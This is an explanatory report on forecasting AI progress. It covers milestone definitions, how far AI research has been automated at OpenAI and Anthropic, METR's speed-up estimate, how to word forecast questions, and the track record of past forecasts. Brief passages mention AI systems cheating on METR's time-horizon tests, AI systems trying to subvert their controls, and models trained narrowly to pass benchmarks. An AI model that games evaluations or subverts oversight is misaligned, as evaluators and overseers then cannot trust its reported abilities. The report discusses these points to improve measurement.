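In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one year. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

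Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, uses milestones based on what would happen if people stopped working. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, explains them with farming. Tractors have made farmers far more productive, but if every farmer stopped work, output would fall to zero. Machines reach **adequacy** when they can make some progress without people, however slowly. At **parity**, losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people would. At **supremacy**, removing the people would speed up progress, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer.

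Cotra applies all three to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. Her dates from early 2026 are far apart, as are those of Redwood Research's author:

| Milestone | Cotra | Redwood Research's author |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Within a couple of years | Not given |
| AI research parity | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| AI research supremacy | Within a year of parity | Not given |
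| AI production parity | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 (his version includes winning wars) |

Cotra's forecast for when AI will be able to do AI research could therefore be two, four or five years, depending on the definition. She notes that when forecasts are this short, changing the definition can easily double or triple them.

Subtracting one milestone's forecast date from another's usually overstates the time between them. A Redwood Research author puts his median dates for research parity and for AI that beats the top experts at remote work about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects a gap of only about 1.75 years. Both forecasts have a long tail of very late dates, and those tails push the later median further out.

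Another of Cotra's milestones is self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz and make chips. Cotra chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Her January 2026 forecast, given in Planned Obsolescence, was that it might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes it might never happen. They disagree about almost everything that would have to happen first, from humanoid robots to tacit knowledge.

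These definitions are clear, but nobody can test most of them directly. No company will dismiss all its researchers to see whether it has reached parity, and Cotra doubts that anyone would notice adequacy, because handing research over to a barely adequate system would be pointless. AI companies instead publish figures on how much work their models do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI publicly aimed to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target, defining an intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported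 that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures show that much of the work still falls to a human supervisor, but they don't refute the September claim, because an intern who fails at most one-day tasks alone can still be useful to a good supervisor.

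Naam reads OpenAI's internal data as evidence of slow progress, while OpenAI emphasises how quickly success rates have risen. A rough calculation suggests that both can be right. If METR's curve fits OpenAI's figures, the agents' 50% time horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while their 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but hardly any better at reliably completing short ones. The 80% values are uncertain because they extend the curve to much shorter tasks than the ones OpenAI reported. If the pattern is real, it supports Naam's view of full automation, which needs reliability, and OpenAI's view of assistance, where a researcher can discard failures.

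OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents would do as well as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, perhaps because people think harder when weighing a trade-off than when estimating a multiplier.

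Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This doesn't establish who decided what the code should do, which Anthropic tries to measure with a newer index. In September the company announced that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an outside check would be useful.

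*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports a small independent test in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents received the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit a distinction that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes in *Import AI 455* (2026). He argues that companies already have what they need to automate the engineering side of AI development, while creative research ideas depend on further progress.

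### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Whether models are improving faster matters more to the feedback loop in AI research than how much of the work AI does. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the statement was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2 and a figure above 2 described as plausible.

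METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as that.

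Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up falls from a factor of about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

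Outsiders can't resolve these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

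Even a real doubling wouldn't mean the loop sustains itself. A loop strength of 0.5 would eventually double the rate of progress, as long as staff and chips keep growing as before. A self-sustaining loop would need a productivity gain of about 12 times over 16 index points. In October, Anthropic's employees reported a gain of about that size from the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). However, the internal model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points. The answers also came from informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence.

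A better reason to take the trend seriously is that METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

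### What a research lead is worth

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rival, and automation doubles the leader's pace while the rival's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress and the rival one, so the lead has grown from 6 months of progress to 18. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid acceleration could turn a small technical advantage into a large difference in power between companies or states.

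The leader's models could still be bad at everyday tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect any self-sustaining acceleration to come first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. RAND's review asks whether a capability changes an existing risk, and by that test a lead limited to such work could matter a great deal. A state that could find software flaws a year before its rivals might gain access to their military networks, even if its AI couldn't reliably book a hotel. Turning the same lead into more ships or factories would be much harder, because they depend on physical production.

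Physical production also limits how far a company with automated researchers can pull ahead. Until AI reaches parity in production, the company still relies on people to make its chips and build its power stations. A government that controls a necessary part of that supply could slow the company down without having a good model of its own. Automated researchers also compete with experiments and paying customers for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

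A rival can stop the lead from growing by automating its own research too. If the rival in the example does this six months after the leader, its pace also doubles. The gap then stays at 12 months of progress at the old pace, or 6 months at the new one. For the same reason, if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind while the leaders' pace doubles, the gap in capability will double, and a comparison in months won't show it.

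A rival that steals a model's parameters closes much of the gap at once, faster than it could by imitating the model, because it gets the automated researcher as well as the product. But it needs chips to run what it stole. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies and experiments, and would fall behind again unless it kept stealing. Better security therefore protects a lead, but it doesn't guarantee that the leader will use its advantage well.

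The strategic weight of automating AI research depends partly on who controls the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a company with automated researchers needs fewer human ones, so a handful of people could decide which dangerous capabilities to develop. Researchers who might have objected or resigned would no longer be there. But automation could also free people to supervise AI, and AI systems leave more detailed records than human employees do. Which effect is stronger depends on what companies do with the time they save.

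Governments may find it hard to tell who is ahead. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that research automation will happen gradually and almost entirely out of public view. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to collect data confidentially, including how companies divide their computing power, how much they spend on capital rather than staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert their controls. Public models are a poor substitute for such data. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's benchmark estimate rose to 1.9 because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

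## How to write a forecast question about AI capability

The wording of a question about AI can move researchers' answers by decades. The best evidence comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which put two versions of much the same question to different groups of AI researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One version asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every occupation. The researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

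Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both versions of the question also told people to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the forecasts, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation version first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have ignored the instruction about adoption.

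The way a survey asks for probabilities also affects the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave its chance of happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the task version, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the survey gives them equal weight.

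AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. These dates were 5 and 18 years earlier than in the previous survey, but still 56 years apart. The answers were over 18 months old when published, and only about 10% of the researchers invited had replied.

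Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the two versions from 2023 and got a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He recommends reporting a range like this instead of a single year. That is more honest than quoting 2047 alone, but a 55-year range is little help to someone deciding something before 2030, who would do better to ask a different question.

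### What the current AGI dates refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

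Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert's date for it is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. Both groups put the chance that it arrives before 2100 at only 80%. Combining the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance by about 2057, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two AGI questions. To satisfy *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from "less than 100 hours of real-time play". A copy of the criteria for the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), includes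 "a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" and "general robotic capabilities".

Individual forecasters use their own definitions. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The table lists his date beside the others, using Metaculus's medians from late July 2026.

| Question | What has to happen | 50% date |
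|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes harder tests, some of them involving robots | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
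| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Different people gave these answers at different times, so wording doesn't explain the whole range. But an AI that could do all office work and couldn't control a robot would fail the harder Metaculus question and might still satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's. Because the questions describe different events, an average of the dates wouldn't be a forecast of any of them.

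A looser definition produces much earlier dates. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that at least matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is too small for precise comparisons with the other surveys.

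### Why the "weakly general AI" date moved later

The median for the easier Metaculus question was 19 April 2027 when Metaculus had 1,674 forecasters. It later moved to October 2027, then to 11 April 2028 on a Metaculus list from spring 2026, and to 23 August 2028 by late July. AI was improving quickly during this time, and the move to later dates doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had seen something discouraging.

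Part of the shift could come from the passage of time alone. The forecast with a median of April 2027 included a 25% chance that the question would resolve by 9 January 2026. When that date passed without a resolution, forecasters had to move that 25% to later dates. If they changed nothing else, their new median would be the old 62.5th percentile. A straight line between the old median and the old upper quartile, June 2030, puts that at November 2028. The actual median in July 2026 was slightly earlier, so forecasters needn't have become more pessimistic about AI.

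The criteria help explain why better models hadn't resolved the question. The rules allow the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. AI companies train on huge amounts of text and rarely disclose what is in it, so a model could ace the exam without anyone being able to show that its training data met this limit. School mathematics is hardly the obstacle, since *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry that year. A company selling office software also has little reason to teach its model an Atari game. In the Turing test, a commercial chatbot might give itself away by refusing a request that a person would accept.

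The median for the harder Metaculus question moved only from July to October 2032. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI progress generally, that date should have moved a good deal too. The comparison is imperfect because the groups of forecasters changed and the harder question had less probability on dates that have now passed, but it suggests that the easier question's median shifted mostly because of that question's own rules and deadline.

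Forecasters' votes don't establish what might move the date. On the question's page, a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22 votes, while a serious suggestion about power-grid delays and chip export controls had none.

### Precise and vague targets

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, proposes two main tests for a forecasting target. It should track something people care about and be easy to forecast. He adds, more tentatively, that it should be simple or concrete and depend only on the AI, not on other facts about the world. A concrete target also makes it easier to agree afterwards whether the forecast was right.

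The "weakly general AI" question does badly on the first test because hardly anyone's plans depend on whether an AI can play *Montezuma's Revenge*. "Transformative AI" does better on that test, but the term is ambiguous. Stein-Perlman gives the example of an AI from 2025 that would take ten years to transform society and one from 2026 that would take one year. The later system would transform society first, but the earlier one was already capable of it, so it isn't clear which counts as the first transformative AI.

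The Forecasting Research Institute also asks when an AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. This question does better on both tests, because an employer might act on the event and an evaluator can measure it. The median forecast is 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

Stein-Perlman prefers targets that depend only on the AI. That is sensible for capability questions, but applying it to every question would rule out forecasts of jobs and productivity, which many people want. Forecasters can avoid this by asking separately about a capability and its consequences, then estimating how much the consequences depend on the capability.

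He also lists assumptions that questions often leave out, such as whether forecasters should suppose that no catastrophe happens first and whether safety concerns might slow AI development. The second assumption has become more important. Wiblin cites a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, who want an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI progress. A forecaster who expects that effort to succeed will give later dates than one instructed to ignore it.

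The philosopher Toby Ord objects to precision for a more basic reason. He forecasts AI mainly to judge when work on making it safe must be finished. If he forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date related to his deadline. He would also have to estimate how hard the last 1% of jobs were, even though some of them might stay with people because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. He prefers to forecast when AI will be capable of causing dramatic changes to civilisation, and accepts that this is vague.

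The last few jobs can matter a lot to a forecast. Suppose, as a simple model, that AI can do half of remote jobs today and that the odds it can do a given job double every year. It would reach 90% after 3.2 years and 99% after 6.6, so more than half the wait would be for the last nine percentage points. If the law reserved 2% of jobs for people, AI might never replace people in 99% of jobs, even if it could do them all.

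The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation. If there were 200 of them and AI had an independent 99% chance of qualifying in each, it would have only a 13% chance of qualifying in all. In reality the chances aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher, but one difficult occupation could still delay the date when AI meets the definition by years.

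Ord's objection is therefore a strong argument against very high cutoffs, but a weaker one against precision in general. A question writer can set the cutoff at 90% instead of 99% and exclude work that people specifically want a human to do. AI Impacts excludes such work, giving jury service as an example.

A vague target may be better for someone making a private plan, especially if the event they care about could happen in ways that no list of criteria would cover. It is less useful when other people have to agree on whether the event has happened. One critic of Ord's approach points out that people could argue for years about whether AI is able to take over from humanity, just as they now argue about AGI. Anyone who wants to compare forecasters, score them or sign a contract needs a precise question.

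### Replacing "AGI by 2030?"

"AGI by 2030?" leaves AGI undefined and is unclear about whether 2030 itself counts. The table below replaces it with five questions. They start with software because evaluators can test software skills relatively well and both businesses and attackers can use them. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Subject | The answer is yes if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system completes at least 50 of 100 new software projects, each of which took a professional at least 160 hours | End of 2028 |
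| Cost and reliability | An AI system completes at least 80 of the same projects, at no more than a quarter of the professionals' cost, including the cost of checking | End of 2028 |
| Deployment | In a survey of at least 1,000 US firms that employ programmers, at least 30% had AI complete a project of this size in the previous three months | End of 2029 |
| Economic effect | US output per hour in non-farm businesses grows by an average of at least 3% a year over 2029 and 2030, in official figures published by mid-2031 | End of 2030 |
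| Security effect | A government investigation finds that AI agents carried out most of a cyberattack that caused at least $1 billion in direct losses | End of 2030 |

The first two questions need additional rules. An evaluator with no financial ties to AI developers should commission the projects and keep them private. The professionals should have at least five years' experience and be new to the code. Developers must submit a finished system before the evaluator reveals any projects, and the system gets one attempt at each, without human help. A project counts as complete only if two independent reviewers would put the result into use without further work.

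At $100 an hour, 100 projects of 160 hours each would cost $1.6 million in professionals' time. Using 20 projects would cut that to $320,000 but make the result depend more on luck. A system with a true success rate of 70% would have about a 24% chance of completing at least 16 of 20 projects, and so appearing to reach 80%. With 100 projects, its chance of completing at least 80 would be about 2%. The question writer should secure funding for the test before asking anyone for a forecast.

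The reviewers' standard also has a large effect on the answer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's output on thousands of text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, the paper projects 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030. But that projection is for "minimally sufficient quality", and a law firm or a newspaper might demand more. Someone interested in office work could add a sixth question based on these tasks, as long as it states the quality required.

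The deployment question counts completed projects because weaker measures of use can be hard to interpret. For example, Portfolio reports that experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10%. "Assist" could mean anything from correcting a paragraph to writing a whole report.

AI companies' revenue would be easier to track than productivity, but it doesn't measure what customers gain and can mislead over short periods. Wiblin calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew over five and a half months in 2026 at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. An unusually good month might decide a question based on an annualised figure.

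For the security effect, the question writer has to decide how serious an attack must be to count. A survey of 272 experts led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harms, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). That standard is reasonable for ranking the worst risks, but security planners also need to prepare for smaller attacks, and people could argue about which harms are "comparable". A $1 billion threshold leaves less room for argument, though investigators would still have to establish what the AI did.

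### Linking the questions

Alexander forecasts AI's capability and its adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He then forecasts the "diffusion gap" between that point and when AI actually does half of them, with a 25% chance that the gap will be under 3 years and a 50% chance that it will be under 10. Someone who disagrees with him can say whether they disagree about the technology or about how fast employers will use it.

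The five questions can be linked in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives the capability question a 60% chance of resolving yes and, if it does, gives the cost and reliability question a 50% chance. They put the chance of deployment at 40% if AI passes both tests, 10% if it passes only the capability test, and 2% if it passes neither. They put the chance of fast productivity growth at 35% with deployment and 15% without it, since productivity can rise for other reasons. They put the chance of the cyberattack at 20% if AI passes the capability test and 5% if it doesn't. Reliability doesn't affect the chance of the attack in this example, because a failed attempt does attackers little harm.

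These numbers are invented, but together they imply how each result should change the other forecasts:

| What is known | Deployment | Economic effect | Security effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 16% | 18% | 14% |
| AI fails the capability test | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| AI passes the capability test | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| AI also passes the cost and reliability test | 40% | 23% | 20% |

The links also let us check whether the forecaster's answers are consistent. If the same person had directly given deployment a 35% chance, at least one of their answers would be wrong.

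Suppose an investor can pay $100 million for a stake in a company that will be worth $300 million if deployment happens and nothing if it doesn't. The investment makes money on average only if the chance of deployment is above about 33%. It therefore loses money on average at 16%, and also at 25%, after AI has passed the capability test. It becomes worthwhile only when AI passes the cost and reliability test and the chance rises to 40%. By then the shares may cost more, so an investor who expects good news might have a reason to buy earlier.

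For a security agency, a $50 million programme that would halve the chance of the $1 billion attack is worthwhile if that chance is above 10%. At the current 14%, the programme would prevent an average of $70 million in losses, so the agency should start now. It has no reason to wait for the cost and reliability test, because the result wouldn't change the chance of an attack. If AI failed the capability test, the expected saving would fall to $25 million, and the agency could reconsider whether to spend any remaining money.

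Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts should also be conditional on what decision makers do. The agency needs to know both that an attack has a 14% chance and that the programme would reduce this to 7%. The MIT and Queensland survey used a similar comparison. Experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without further measures, and five did with cost-effective mitigation.

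Conditional questions need careful wording. Governments may fund security programmes mainly when they expect an attack, so attacks could be more common where a programme exists, even if the programme makes them less likely. The question should therefore ask how the chance of an attack would change if the government funded the same programme whether or not it expected an attack.

### How good questions go wrong

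A developer may meet a question's criteria by training a model just for the tests. For the "weakly general AI" question, someone could train an existing language model specifically on SAT mathematics, ambiguous pronouns and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one model, as the question seems to require, but it might be no better at anything else. This is much harder if the projects are private and the system must be submitted in advance.

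The rules also have to cover cheating during the test. With a threshold of 100 hours, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed or failed depending on how METR counted its cheating. For the capability question above, reviewers should examine the system's logs and count cheating as failure.

The organisation behind a benchmark may change or withdraw it before the deadline. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between top models within two years of release. METR's revisions in early 2026 would have switched the answer from no to yes on a question asking whether Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was at least 40 minutes. A forecast question should specify the version of the test and name a second evaluator who can run it if the first stops.

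Cancelling the question whenever an evaluator withdraws the test introduces a bias. Evaluators often retire a test because AI has become too good at it, so this rule would discard many of the cases in which progress was fastest. It would be better to count the answer as yes if a system had already passed when the test was withdrawn, and to cancel the question only if nobody could establish the result.

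Sometimes only a company has the evidence needed to resolve a question. Sarma and colleagues note that AI developers are in the best position to measure how much of their own research AI has automated, but may be reluctant to share the results. Metaculus deals with secrecy by asking when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". That makes the question easier to resolve but combines two forecasts. If a capability has a 60% chance of existing by 2028 and companies would announce it half the time, the chance of a public announcement is only 30%. An investor in a company that needs to sell the system may care most about the chance of an announcement, while a security agency should care about the chance that the capability exists. They need separate questions about whether a capability exists and whether outsiders will be able to test it.

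A panel of experts can settle cases that the written rules don't cover, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question. But forecasters then have to predict both what AI will do and how the experts will judge it. The institute once reported an answer to this kind of question as if it were an ordinary probability. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after criticism, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to decide that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress.

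The 23% is an expected share of the vote, so the chance of a majority choosing that scenario could be far lower. Someone certain of slow progress might still expect some panellists to disagree. In the Cybernews survey, for example, 5.9% of researchers said superintelligence already existed. A panel question should ask for the probability that a stated majority will agree, and the organisers should fix the panel's membership rules before forecasting begins.

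## How accurate forecasts of capability milestones have been

When a forecast question has written criteria and a deadline, anyone can check the answer and score the people who made predictions. The usual method is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always gets 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, and 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

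In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened. Three of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models, and it raised all three.

| Risk | Median probability of a higher rating | Brier score |
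|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.49 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the weapons question, because many forecasters doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

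Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. If every event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always answers 70% should average a Brier score of 0.21, and one who always answers 50% should average 0.25. It would take about 84 independent questions for that expected gap to reach twice its standard error, and none of the records below has that many.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

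In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. A single model, Minerva, had raised the record from 7%.

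Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following June. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range, and the result on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Both are close to the middle. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

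Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by AI experts from a separate tournament and then that tournament's superforecasters. But his own score was based on two questions, and because the tournament's forecasts were for 2024, he judged them against Metaculus's later predictions instead of actual results.

The real results mostly supported him. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in the tournament in 2022. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

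| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these misses. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either.

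Forecasters did much better in the AI Digest survey. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 1 means matching a strong human solution.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
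| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so some respondents had useful information that others lacked. Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, partly because some forecasters expected companies to avoid publicising high hacking scores.

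The overestimate on SWE-bench puzzled Epoch AI's writer, who doubted that faulty questions were to blame. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes a February 2026 audit by OpenAI that makes this explanation more likely. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so even an excellent system might have struggled to score much above 84%. Some forecasters may have judged the models' abilities correctly but overestimated their scores because the tests were faulty.

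Epoch AI also notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together. One unexpectedly good model can therefore make a forecaster wrong on all of them, so the survey contained fewer than five independent tests of anyone's judgement.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was too cautious again in late 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast soon after the survey closed on 20 December, scoring 33%.

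The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but five solved problems are too few to show that they were wrong by four years. A reader commented on the institute's post that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With 15 problems, a rough 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time, and only the best score counts, so one lucky result permanently settles the question.

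The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon looked too low almost as quickly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

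METR's November update probably settles the question, though the deadline is 31 December. Faisal relays a report that the best models now have a 50% horizon of about a working week. For METR's leading models earlier in 2026, the 50% horizon was 4 to 10 times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now roughly 4 to 9 hours, which is above all three medians. The experts' median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon also looks very late.

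### AI 2027

Forecasts of benchmark scores have therefore tended to be too low, with SWE-bench the clearest exception. Forecasts of what AI agents would do in practice have a more mixed record. The best-known of these forecasts are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

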